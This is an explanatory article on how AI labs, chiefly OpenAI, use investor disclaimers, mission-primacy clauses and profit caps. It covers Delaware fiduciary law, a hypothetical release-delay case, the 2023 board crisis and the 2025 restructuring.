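# Investor disclaimers and mission-primacy clauses in the financing of AI labs

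## What conflict are these clauses meant to settle?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence need more money than donors will give, so they sell stakes to investors. A few tell those investors in writing that a public mission comes before returns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust whose members have no financial stake elect most of its board. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit.

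An investor disclaimer is a written warning that the company does not promise investors a return and that they may not get one. A mission-primacy clause is a term in a founding document or contract that ranks the company's stated mission above profit. Both exist because a lab that takes outside money can end up owing incompatible things to different people.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's restructuring plans. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that computing power and staff would cost billions, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. From then on it had both a mission to serve and investors who hoped for a return.

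### Returns, mission and safety

A lab's obligations to its investors come from a deal. The investors provide capital, and the people who run the company take on a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for those they serve.

The mission is a goal the company sets for itself. OpenAI's founding articles commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated benefit, which includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

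A lab also has a duty of non-endangerment, which is the moral duty not to expose people to serious risk without justification. It has this duty towards the public whether or not any contract mentions it, much as a driver has it towards pedestrians.

The mission and the public's safety can both stand in the way of profit, but they can also conflict with each other, because a mission to benefit humanity can be a reason to hurry. If a new model would speed up medical research, releasing it sooner brings those benefits sooner. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals also has a mission-based reason to stay ahead of them. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, makes this second argument when it says that to be effective, OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The Charter also treats the mission as a possible reason to stop racing, since it commits OpenAI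 to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first.

People who bear the risk can object that nobody asked them and that much of the gain may go to others. A large total benefit does not fully answer that objection. A company can also rewrite its mission, but it cannot release itself from the duty not to endanger people. Courts tend to hear from parties other than the people at risk. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) observed that the jury in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI had to consider whether Musk had been wronged, when the better question was whether everyone else had been.

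Philosophers have a name for the predicament this can produce. In a moral dilemma an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds a condition for a genuine one, that neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind therefore fails to qualify, since preventing harm clearly wins. A self-imposed dilemma is a conflict of duties that an agent faces because of commitments it chose to make, as when someone makes two promises knowing that they conflict. A lab that courts investors while endangering the public resembles this person, with one difference: only the commitment to investors is of the lab's own making. The duty not to endanger people was there already. (Philosophers disagree about whether avoidable conflicts of this kind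 are real dilemmas at all.)

### The release-delay case

Suppose a lab has a model ready for release. If it waits six months to do more safety work, its investors will lose $10 billion, but the chance that the model causes a disaster killing a million people will fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) would fall from 100 to 10. This example assumes that no statute or regulation forbids the release, and it leaves aside what competitors might do in the meantime.

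The delay costs investors about $111 million for each expected death it prevents. That is a high price, and the case alone does not settle whether an immediate release would be unjustified. Still, investors' returns favour release, while non-endangerment, at least on its face, favours waiting. The mission could favour either, depending on how much good the model would do in those six months.

### What ordinary law lets directors do

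Delaware is the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its default rules are the baseline against which any special clause has to make a difference. Those rules apply when a corporation's founding document, its certificate of incorporation, contains nothing unusual. (Lawyers also call this document the charter. It is a different thing from the OpenAI Charter.)

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation's benefit rather than their own. Care concerns process, so directors must inform themselves and look critically at what managers tell them. In a speech, Lori Will, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, gave the current orthodox view that both duties exist to produce long-term value for stockholders. Employees, customers and the environment can be, in her words, "a means, but not an end" (Will 2026,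 *Back to Basics*). She argues that a board would be accountable to nobody if it could defend any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it.

Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess directors' informed, disinterested, good-faith decisions, even those that turn out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts usually intervene over a failure of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, and that a corporation's charter can exempt directors from paying damages even then. This exemption does not cover disloyalty.

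Directors should try to increase the company's long-run value for its stockholders, but a judge will normally ask only whether they were honest, informed and free of conflicts. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) calls the first the "standard of conduct" and the second the "standard of review". Miller (2023) makes a related distinction between means and ends. Directors get great deference on how to produce stockholder value, including how long to wait for it, but they may not choose a different goal.

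The duty to stockholders does bind in some cases. The best-known example involves craigslist, the classified-advertising site, which founder Craig Newmark and chief executive James Buckmaster ran largely as a community service. Most listings were free, and the company made little effort to maximize its profits. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the shares, in a deal that paid Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. Three years later eBay launched a rival site. The two men, who controlled the board, responded with several defensive measures, including a rights plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake harder to sell as a block. They argued that the plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

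The court rejected this and cancelled the rights plan. Chandler (2010) held in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* that promoting other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and that the two directors had made no serious attempt to show that it did. He reasoned that they were bound by the duties of a for-profit company because they had chosen that form and voluntarily taken eBay's money.

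The decision was narrower than an order to maximize profit, though people sometimes read it that way. eBay had challenged the defensive measures, and the court did not make craigslist start charging for its listings. Chandler also tested the rights plan under a stricter standard than the business judgment rule, because boards can use such plans to entrench themselves. Under the business judgment rule, he said, a court would not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately help stockholders. Had Newmark and Buckmaster been the only stockholders, there would have been nobody to object, but they got into legal trouble by using their power against a fellow stockholder while openly declining to pursue stockholder wealth.

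The duty is stricter when a company is for sale. In the 1980s the directors of Revlon, the cosmetics company, favoured one bidder partly because it agreed to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was disloyal. Laster explains that once the board had decided to sell the company for cash, helping noteholders could no longer benefit stockholders later, so the directors' job was to get the best price. Suppose one bidder for an AI lab promises to keep the six-month delay, and another offers a billion dollars more and intends to release the model at once. An ordinary board that had put the lab up for a cash sale could not choose the lower offer on the ground that it was safer for the public.

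Outside such situations, a sceptic can fairly ask why an AI lab needs special clauses at all. Directors can already pay for safety if they connect it to the company's long-run value, which is not hard to do because disasters bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) goes further, arguing that Delaware law does not require a board to pursue profit through harms to outsiders that it wants to avoid, and that the real check on directors here is whether stockholders put up with their choices. This reading gives directors more freedom than Will's or Chandler's, but the difference would seldom matter in practice to a careful board.

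The sceptic is right that the business judgment rule permits a board to delay a release, but the rule doesn't require delay and gives equal protection to a board that goes ahead. In *McRitchie*, a stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that most of its investors also owned shares in hundreds of other companies, so the directors had to consider the damage Meta did to the wider economy. Laster dismissed the claim. He held that directors serve their company's stockholders as investors in that company, and that corporate law is "the wrong tool for the job" of controlling harm to outsiders. That job belongs to regulation, and directors may not knowingly break the law, however profitable it would be.

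So the directors of an ordinary corporation may release the model in the release-delay case. They should first inform themselves about the danger, and they need a system for monitoring it, since Delaware boards must monitor "mission-critical" risks, meaning those central to the business (Gadinis 2026). But they owe no fiduciary duty to the million people who might die.

They may also wait, provided they believe in good faith that waiting serves the company over the long run. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* gives Anthropic's value as nearly $1 trillion. If the lab is worth that much and the disaster would wipe it out, lowering the chance of disaster by 9 in 100,000 is worth about $90 million to stockholders, less than a hundredth of what the delay costs them. To close the gap, the directors would have to rely on benefits that are harder to measure, such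 as customers' trust or gentler treatment by regulators. A court would probably not check their arithmetic, but directors who thought the delay was a net loss for stockholders and invented a business reason for it would violate the standard of conduct even if nobody caught them. If they gave their real reason, that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people is too high regardless of the effect on the company, they would invite the objection that defeated Newmark and Buckmaster.

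### Telling investors, ranking aims, choosing who decides

This leaves room for special clauses, and different kinds have quite different effects. A disclaimer is a warning to investors. In the release-delay case, an investor who had read one could hardly claim to be surprised by a $10 billion loss. But the disclaimer would not oblige anyone to wait, so directors could warn every investor and still release the model without delay.

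A priority clause ranks aims. In 2019 OpenAI announced that investors in its new subsidiary had to sign agreements putting its obligation to the OpenAI Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Delaware law also leaves room for such rankings in a corporation's certificate of incorporation. Laster writes that the certificate can narrow the company's purpose, limit the directors' powers, or state for whose benefit they must act. Nobody in the case had adopted the clauses he was discussing, and he wrote only that the most direct version "would seem to" shift directors' duties. With a ranking in place, the lab's directors could give their real reason for waiting, so long as the mission supported it. But a clause that puts the mission above profit does not also put safety above the mission. If the directors thought that six months of faster medical research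 would save more than 90 lives, the same clause would support release.

A control device determines who applies the ranking. It may give a trust the power to elect directors, or a committee the power to halt a release. The aim is to take the decision away from people who stand to lose the $10 billion. Someone with that power and no shares in the company has less reason to skew the estimates in favour of release, but she may still decide that 1 in 10,000 is low enough and allow the release.

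## What did OpenAI's warning to investors say, and what did it do in law?

OpenAI put the warning in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, a for-profit company that took in investors' money from January 2023. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), called members, set it up through an operating agreement, a contract that can change the duties the company's managers owe. OpenAI also displayed the warning in a box on its website, where the German technology site Heise found it in 2024 and reported it under the headline *Investments are donations*.

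### The notice, sentence by sentence

OpenAI's warning began by calling the purchase "a high-risk investment" and telling investors that they "could lose their capital contribution and not see any return". Young companies routinely give private investors similar warnings. These words give the company no new powers, but they make it hard for an investor to argue later that OpenAI had promised a profit.

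OpenAI advised that it "would be wise" to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to predict "what role money will play" once AGI exists. A donor does not expect the money back. Unusually for a risk warning, the remark about AGI also covers success, since OpenAI might succeed completely and pay its investors handsomely in a world where money no longer mattered much. OpenAI also wrote that the company "may never make a profit", so Heise's account is incomplete in attributing the warning to the uncertain role of money rather than to the chance that OpenAI might fail or never make a profit.

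None of this advice changed anyone's rights. Investors could ignore it without breaching the agreement, and even those who accepted it kept a contractual claim to a share of the profits, which a donor would not have. Investors had insisted on that claim. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers were not willing to donate billions.

In the rest of the notice, OpenAI wrote that the company "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission, which it described here as ensuring that AGI is safe and benefits everyone. The company's duty to that mission, and to the principles in the OpenAI Charter, takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This is the mission-primacy clause. OpenAI also wrote that the company was "under no obligation" to make a profit. The two statements are slightly odd together, since a duty cannot take precedence over an obligation that does not exist.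 OpenAI probably included the mission-primacy clause as a legal precaution, so that if a court found an obligation anyway, it would rank below the mission.

Under the notice, the company could also reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research, development and related expenses "without any obligation to the Members". This may have mattered more to investors in practice than the ranking of mission over profit. If the company took in $20 billion and spent all of it on computing power, there would be nothing to distribute, and the members had agreed in advance not to object. The permission covers only research, development and related expenses, so managers could not rely on it to spend company money on themselves.

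OpenAI ended the notice by referring investors to section 6.4 of the agreement "for additional details", so the notice was a summary and the agreement contained the full terms.

### The capped-profit company

The notice was part of a structure that OpenAI had announced four years earlier, a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), its board had wanted a legal form that could attract $10 billion, which its leaders then thought AGI would cost to build. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners put in money and mostly stay out of management. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP through a manager company that it wholly owned. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and Fortune notes that the investors had no vote on management decisions.

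OpenAI (2019) also described limits on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors. OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". As the Revlon case shows, an ordinary corporate board that had decided on a cash sale could not take that position.

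In January 2023 OpenAI converted the partnership into an LLC and placed it under the newly formed OpenAI Global. Control stayed with the nonprofit.

OpenAI called the design "capped-profit". Each investor could receive returns up to a fixed multiple of the investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who invested $1 billion could collect up to $100 billion. If that stake earned $150 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $50 billion.

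The famous 100-fold cap applied only to that first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the round, whose members included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post written to correct a common misunderstanding of the cap, quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that it was "single digits now". The figures for Microsoft come from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a digest of court papers from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

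| Investment | Amount | Cap | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | varied | varied | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

Microsoft's caps add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times its money. The total matches Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), which drew on Microsoft planning documents that emerged at the trial. Ithildin adds that the $60 billion cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. Compounded, that would double it in just under four years. (OpenAI dropped the caps altogether when it restructured in 2025.)

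Caps this high did little to weaken an investor's interest in profit. In the release-delay case, an investor well below the cap would lose money from the delay much as an ordinary stockholder would. If the investors had already reached their caps, the lost $10 billion would come out of the nonprofit's share instead. A cap can therefore shift the financial incentive for a quick release from the investors to the nonprofit, which is supposed to guard the mission.

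### What Delaware lets a contract do

The duties of corporate directors are built into the corporate form, and the parties cannot eliminate them by contract, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026). Under section 18-1101 of Delaware's LLC Act (Justia, *2012 Delaware Code*, 2012), however, an LLC's operating agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate the duties that managers and members owe, including fiduciary duties. Delaware gives limited partnerships the same freedom, according to *Elimination of Fiduciary Duties* (2006), so OpenAI already had it as a limited partnership in 2019. If an agreement does not address these duties, the ordinary fiduciary duties apply.

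An agreement can use this freedom to eliminate fiduciary duties, which leaves managers free to pursue the mission and answerable to investors only for keeping to the contract. Or it can redirect those duties, so that managers must serve the mission rather than the investors' returns.

OpenAI seems to have redirected fiduciary duties toward its mission. In its 2019 announcement, it described the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the aims of the OpenAI Charter. In a follow-up letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the later LLC agreement had changed the company's duties by contract to match those of the nonprofit. A journalist's article, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, also treats the precedence clause as legally binding on management.

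That is probably right, but the published words don't quite prove it. They mention "the Company's duty" to the mission without naming the managers or expressly waiving any duty the managers owed to investors. Delaware courts generally expect clear language before they treat a fiduciary duty as waived. The agreement's full text would presumably settle the point, but Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that the text was not public. If the agreement's terms were weaker than the notice, an investor might have had a stronger case than the notice suggests.

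### What an investor could still sue over

Even an agreement that eliminates every fiduciary duty must leave one protection in place, the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which courts read into every contract. According to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2018), judges use it only to fill gaps, supplying what is needed to meet the parties' reasonable expectations as the written terms reflect them.

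Suppose an agreement promised members a payout after any profitable year, and the managers kept moving expenses between years so that no year was ever profitable. If the contract had no rule against this, a court could supply one, because the members would obviously have insisted on it if they had thought of it. But if the contract already lets the company reinvest all its cash, a court has no missing term to supply when the company does so. The advice about donations might still matter a little here, since a member who had received it would struggle to show that they reasonably expected regular payouts.

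The covenant is also much narrower than a fiduciary's duty of good faith. Morris James (2025), writing about *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, explains that a fiduciary must deal fairly with the company and its members, whereas a party to a contract must act in good faith with regard to the contract's terms and purpose. In that case, the court refused to let investors in an LLC use the covenant to bring what was really a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary, investors who have agreed to waive fiduciary duties cannot get them back through the covenant, and this can hold even when minority investors receive something different from what the majority investor gets.

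Investors can normally also sue over a breach of the agreement's express terms, such as a failure to pay a distribution that is due. But an operating agreement may remove liability for breach of contract, as well as for breach of duty, as long as it keeps liability for bad-faith violations of the implied covenant. Morris James quotes this provision, section 18-1101(e), in an article and suggests that leaving some room for traditional fiduciary duties may still be wise.

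An operating agreement cannot excuse lying to investors. Federal rules against securities fraud apply to private as well as public sales, and federal law voids any contract term that waives compliance with them. A general warning about risk does not excuse a false statement of fact either. If a lab told investors that its new model had passed a safety test it had failed, it could not defend itself by saying it had advised them to think of their money as a donation.

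People outside the company also keep their claims. Section 18-1101 covers duties owed to the company, its members and managers, and anyone else the agreement binds, but not duties owed to the public. No bargain with Microsoft could reduce any duty OpenAI owed the public under the ordinary law of negligence, or its moral duty of non-endangerment.

### The Aestas agreement

Aestas, LLC (2023), a second OpenAI contract, is the operating agreement of a holding company in the OpenAI group, dated 10 April 2023. Its cover has almost the same text about the mission, the mission's precedence over profit and the freedom to reinvest, and also refers the reader to section 6.4. It omits the opening lines about high risk, losing one's capital and the spirit of a donation.

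Aestas held the interests of OpenAI's employees. The agreement let the company require members to withdraw once neither they nor their family affiliates worked for OpenAI. Members normally earned their units over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly. A letter that OpenAI (2024) used for departing staff refers to their units in Aestas Management Company, the parent of Aestas. Outsiders could also buy units, because the agreement let the manager organize sales of fully vested units and choose the buyers.

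Ithildin reports that Aestas, which held the employees' stake, received an interest in OpenAI Global capped at $150 billion. Together with Microsoft's caps, the total is $242 billion, not counting other investors. The nonprofit was entitled to what remained after the capped claims.

OpenAI may have repeated the precedence clause at this level because a waiver in OpenAI Global's operating agreement might not have covered employees, who were several companies further up. An operating agreement binds its parties, and Ithildin lists only two members of OpenAI Global, Microsoft and OAI Corporation. Domdomegg's chart *OpenAI corporate structure*, compiled largely from court papers, traces the chain from Aestas Management Company through Aestas, OpenAI Holdings and OAI Corporation to OpenAI Global.

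It is harder to say why OpenAI left out the donation line. One possible reason is that employees mostly received their units in exchange for work, and they might have disliked being told to think of part of their pay as a gift to their employer.

The copy of the agreement posted online does not include Section 6.4, where the operative wording would most likely be. It contains little beyond the cover, the rules on transfers and withdrawals, and the signature page, so it does not show whether OpenAI eliminated its managers' duties to members or redirected them.

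The posted pages show how much freedom of contract allows. Members could not sell their interests or leave without the company's consent. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims, or the company would cancel their units, including those that had already vested. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not cancel vested units. The manager, OpenAI GP, signed the agreement for itself and, under a power of attorney, for the members. Altman signed for OpenAI GP both times.

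### A six-month delay on OpenAI's terms

Suppose the lab in the release-delay case had OpenAI's 2023 terms, and its managers decided to delay the release. Its investors lose $10 billion and look for someone to sue.

Investors could accuse the managers of disloyalty, but the managers can answer that the company's duty to its mission came first and that the mission was to develop AGI safely. Unlike the directors of craigslist, they don't have to pretend that the delay will eventually make money for investors, or show that avoiding a disaster is worth $10 billion to the company. But they do need to have acted for the mission. The precedence clause would not help them if they delayed the model because they secretly owned shares in a competitor.

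A claim for breach of contract would fare no better, because the company never promised to make a profit or to release anything by a certain date. The implied covenant adds little, since the agreement already deals with what happens when the mission and profit conflict. That leaves misrepresentation. If the managers had already decided on the delay and sold new stakes while telling buyers that release was a week away, those buyers could have a good case. The others would have almost none. (Whether they would have a moral complaint is a separate matter.)

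An investor that is also a commercial partner might have other contracts to rely on, and a clause in an operating agreement would not by itself excuse the breach of a separate contract. Microsoft, for example, had agreements with OpenAI covering cloud computing and the commercial use of its technology. OpenAI seems to have seen this problem early. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not license anything if doing so was contrary to the mission.

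Investors therefore had very little formal power to do anything about a delay, but they still had other kinds of leverage, as the November 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board later showed.

If the managers instead release the model at once, they can rely on the same clause, provided they honestly believe that this serves the mission better than waiting. If they release it only to earn the $10 billion, they are putting profit above the mission, and the company is in breach of its own terms. The investors are unlikely to complain. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could step in, because they oversee the nonprofit's board, which had full control of the company. The people whom the release endangered could not enforce the agreement because they were not parties to it.

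## What happened to the warning when investors' money was at stake?

In November 2023, ten months after OpenAI formed OpenAI Global, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within a week. By the end of October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the operating agreement that contained the warning to investors and removed the profit caps. No court struck the warning down. Investors and employees got most of what they wanted mainly by threatening to withhold money or work that OpenAI could not do without.

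### Five days in November 2023

The board removed Altman as chief executive and director on Friday 17 November, and took Greg Brockman off the board too. It gave little explanation. OpenAI told staff in a memo that there had been a "breakdown of communications", according to Tong, Hu and Godoy, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, a Reuters report from the following Monday. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, an article about a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, says that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. The board never publicly presented the firing as a choice of mission over profit, so the episode is an imperfect test of the mission-primacy clause and a better test of who controlled the company.

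By Monday some investors were taking legal advice because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman was on his way to Microsoft, which had offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that this might leave the venture firms' stakes worthless. Investors were pressing the board to take him back.

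Law professors who spoke to Reuters doubted that the investors could sue successfully. Venture capital firms usually hold board seats or votes in the companies they back, but OpenAI's backers had neither. "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor," said Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought that OpenAI's use of an LLC might further shield the nonprofit's directors, and that investors who found a way to sue would have a "weak case".

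Part of Weitzel's reasoning would apply to any company, and he pointed out that Apple once fired Steve Jobs. The business judgment rule would have let an ordinary Delaware board dismiss Altman without any special clause. But OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, which is the usual alternative to a lawsuit. So the nonprofit's control of the company probably protected the board more than the warning did.

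Employees had no better legal case than investors, but they could leave. By Monday most of the more than 700 staff were threatening to resign unless the company replaced the board, and according to Gioino, nearly all of 770 employees eventually made the same threat. Myers told Tong and colleagues that this gave employees more leverage than the venture capitalists had.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible. Staff who quit one by one would have scattered among many employers, but Microsoft was willing to hire them together and already supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. An operating agreement can limit what its members may claim from a company, but it cannot make them keep working there. If the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company that could no longer build much.

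Many employees also had money at stake because they held units in the company through Aestas. How much that influenced them is disputed. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations suggested in a 2025 petition to California's attorney general that the staff had backed Altman because of their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called this an "outrageous claim" with no support. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they described the staff as mission-driven people who needed no financial motive.

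The 770 people surely had mixed motives, and some may have thought that Altman's return was best for the mission. They also had a financial incentive to prevent a collapse, which would have wiped out much of the value of their units. Leaving for Microsoft would also have put those units at risk, because the Aestas agreement let the company require people who left to withdraw. The threat to leave therefore made most financial sense for people who expected the board to give way or who thought the units were already lost.

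Altman returned on 22 November, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever". Within months it had added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Those are sensible changes, and some might help a future board act on better information. But they did not change the board's dependence on staff who could leave and investors who might not provide more money, which was why it had lost.

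Fortune reported that investors had insisted to Altman that they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to jeopardize their investment again.

### Money that investors could ask to have back

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion, and it reportedly promised to become a public benefit corporation within two years. If it failed, it would have to repay the money with 9% interest, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. Another report says the funding would turn into debt under the same condition. At 9% a year, OpenAI would have owed about $7.8 billion after two years.

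The 2024 investors had a right to get their money back if OpenAI kept the structure that the warning described, which was very different from the terms that investors had accepted in 2023. The new investors could still lose money if the company collapsed, since a bankrupt company repays few of its debts in full.

The mission-primacy clause would probably not have excused OpenAI from paying. It put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", but a debt must be paid whether or not there is a profit. OpenAI would also have owed the money under a separate agreement. So the clause could remain in force unchanged while a new contract required OpenAI to pay for keeping it.

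The following spring, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Together with the earlier condition, this raised the potential cost of keeping the old structure to close to $28 billion in lost funding and repayments.

OpenAI acknowledged this kind of pressure in its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. It wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

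The 2023 warning did not rule this out. A donor unhappy with a charity usually cannot get an old gift back, but she can refuse to give again or offer a larger gift if the charity changes its rules. Investors who took OpenAI's advice and thought of themselves as donors would have had the same options. The warning covered claims on money OpenAI had already received, but by 2024 OpenAI's managers were more worried about the money they had yet to raise.

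### The restructuring proposals

Under OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, the for-profit LLC would become a public benefit corporation in which investors held ordinary shares. The nonprofit would also receive shares but give up control of the business.

That raised the question of what the nonprofit should get in return. Transformer reported a proposed stake of about $37.5 billion, roughly 24% of the company at its valuation then. It found that experts could not say whether the right figure was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a programme on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. On that basis alone, its share would be worth no more than $78.5 billion.

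But the nonprofit had control of the company as well as a share of its profits. A lawyer who had advised on another AI company's funding round said that removing this control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. Chan Loui and her colleague Jill Horwitz thought the law required compensating the nonprofit for giving it up. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the valuation. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure, which suggests that control was worth a lot.

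Chan Loui also doubted that the nonprofit's board would bargain hard, because the directors who might have slowed things down had left after the 2023 crisis. She suggested that the nonprofit's best option might be to "take the money and run".

The nonprofit kept control, at least on paper. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended that control. The LLC would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would continue to oversee it. OpenAI said its board decided this after talking to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten days later it told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The nonprofit would also have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission.

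Those officials supervise charities, which gave them leverage that investors could not waive. It is hard to know how much they changed the plan, but OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to back down.

### OpenAI's case for the change

In its letter, OpenAI argued mainly from cost and competition. It wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier. Among its rivals, Meta planned to invest as much as $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI also said that the capped-profit structure put off investors and employees because it did not give them traditional, easily understood shares.

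OpenAI then argued that staying competitive served its mission. If it could not compete, it said, AGI might end up in the hands of a few people or companies with no charitable purpose. It added that the restructuring would give the nonprofit a large shareholding, which could fund work in health, education and science.

In its 5 May announcement, which the critics' letter quotes, OpenAI gave a slightly different reason for removing the profit caps. It said the caps had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This argument has some merit, because a cap of six or twenty times an investment only matters if the company becomes enormously profitable, and competition makes that less likely. But if such profits were unlikely, the caps should have cost investors little, and it is not obvious why they needed to be removed.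 If investors did place a high value on removing them, they presumably thought there was a fair chance of profits above the caps, which would have gone to the nonprofit.

In the same letter, OpenAI cited its investor warning as evidence of good faith, telling the attorney general that investors had been "clearly notified" that the mission took precedence and that the company might never make a profit. That was true, and a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI had already abandoned its purpose. But it did less to justify a plan that would replace the agreement containing the warning.

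This involved no formal contradiction. Managers who must put the mission first may honestly conclude that the mission needs more capital, and that they can get it only by giving up the rule that puts the mission first. A mission-primacy clause can therefore give managers a reason to repeal it. That reasoning works only if the benefits of the extra money outweigh the harm from weaker protection in future conflicts, and the people who made that judgment also needed the money.

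### What the critics thought OpenAI was giving up

Not For Private Gain (2025) described the May announcement as a possible step in the right direction but said it left most of the problem unsolved. The directors of a public benefit corporation need only balance the mission against investors' interests, unless its certificate of incorporation puts the mission first.

The nonprofit's power to choose directors would not necessarily fix this. If the directors decided that their duty to balance interests required them to favour profit in some case, the nonprofit could dismiss them. But their successors would have the same duty and face the same facts, so they might feel bound to make the same decision, even if they expected to be dismissed too. This is a good argument for changing the written duty as well as the people. It is weaker as a prediction of what directors would do, because the balancing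 rule leaves them a lot of discretion, and a nonprofit that can choose every director will presumably look for people who would use that discretion as it would.

The critics also worried about enforcement, since the attorneys general could oversee the company only through the nonprofit's board. If the nonprofit became a shareholder with fewer powers, that oversight would weaken too.

Their letter compares six safeguards in OpenAI's old structure with its updated plan, assuming that Delaware's default rules apply wherever OpenAI had not committed to something else.

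| Safeguard in the old structure | Position under the May 2025 plan |
|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No, by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | No, by default |
| Caps on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No, by default |
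| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project near AGI | Unknown |

Much of this depended on terms that OpenAI had not yet written or published. Not For Private Gain asked for a certificate of incorporation stating that directors' first duty was to the mission and the OpenAI Charter. It also asked for either stronger powers for the nonprofit or another independent means of enforcement.

### October 2025

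OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025. OpenAI Group PBC replaced the LLC, a certificate of incorporation replaced the operating agreement, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The new certificate puts the mission first only on questions of safety and security, which is part of what the critics had asked for.

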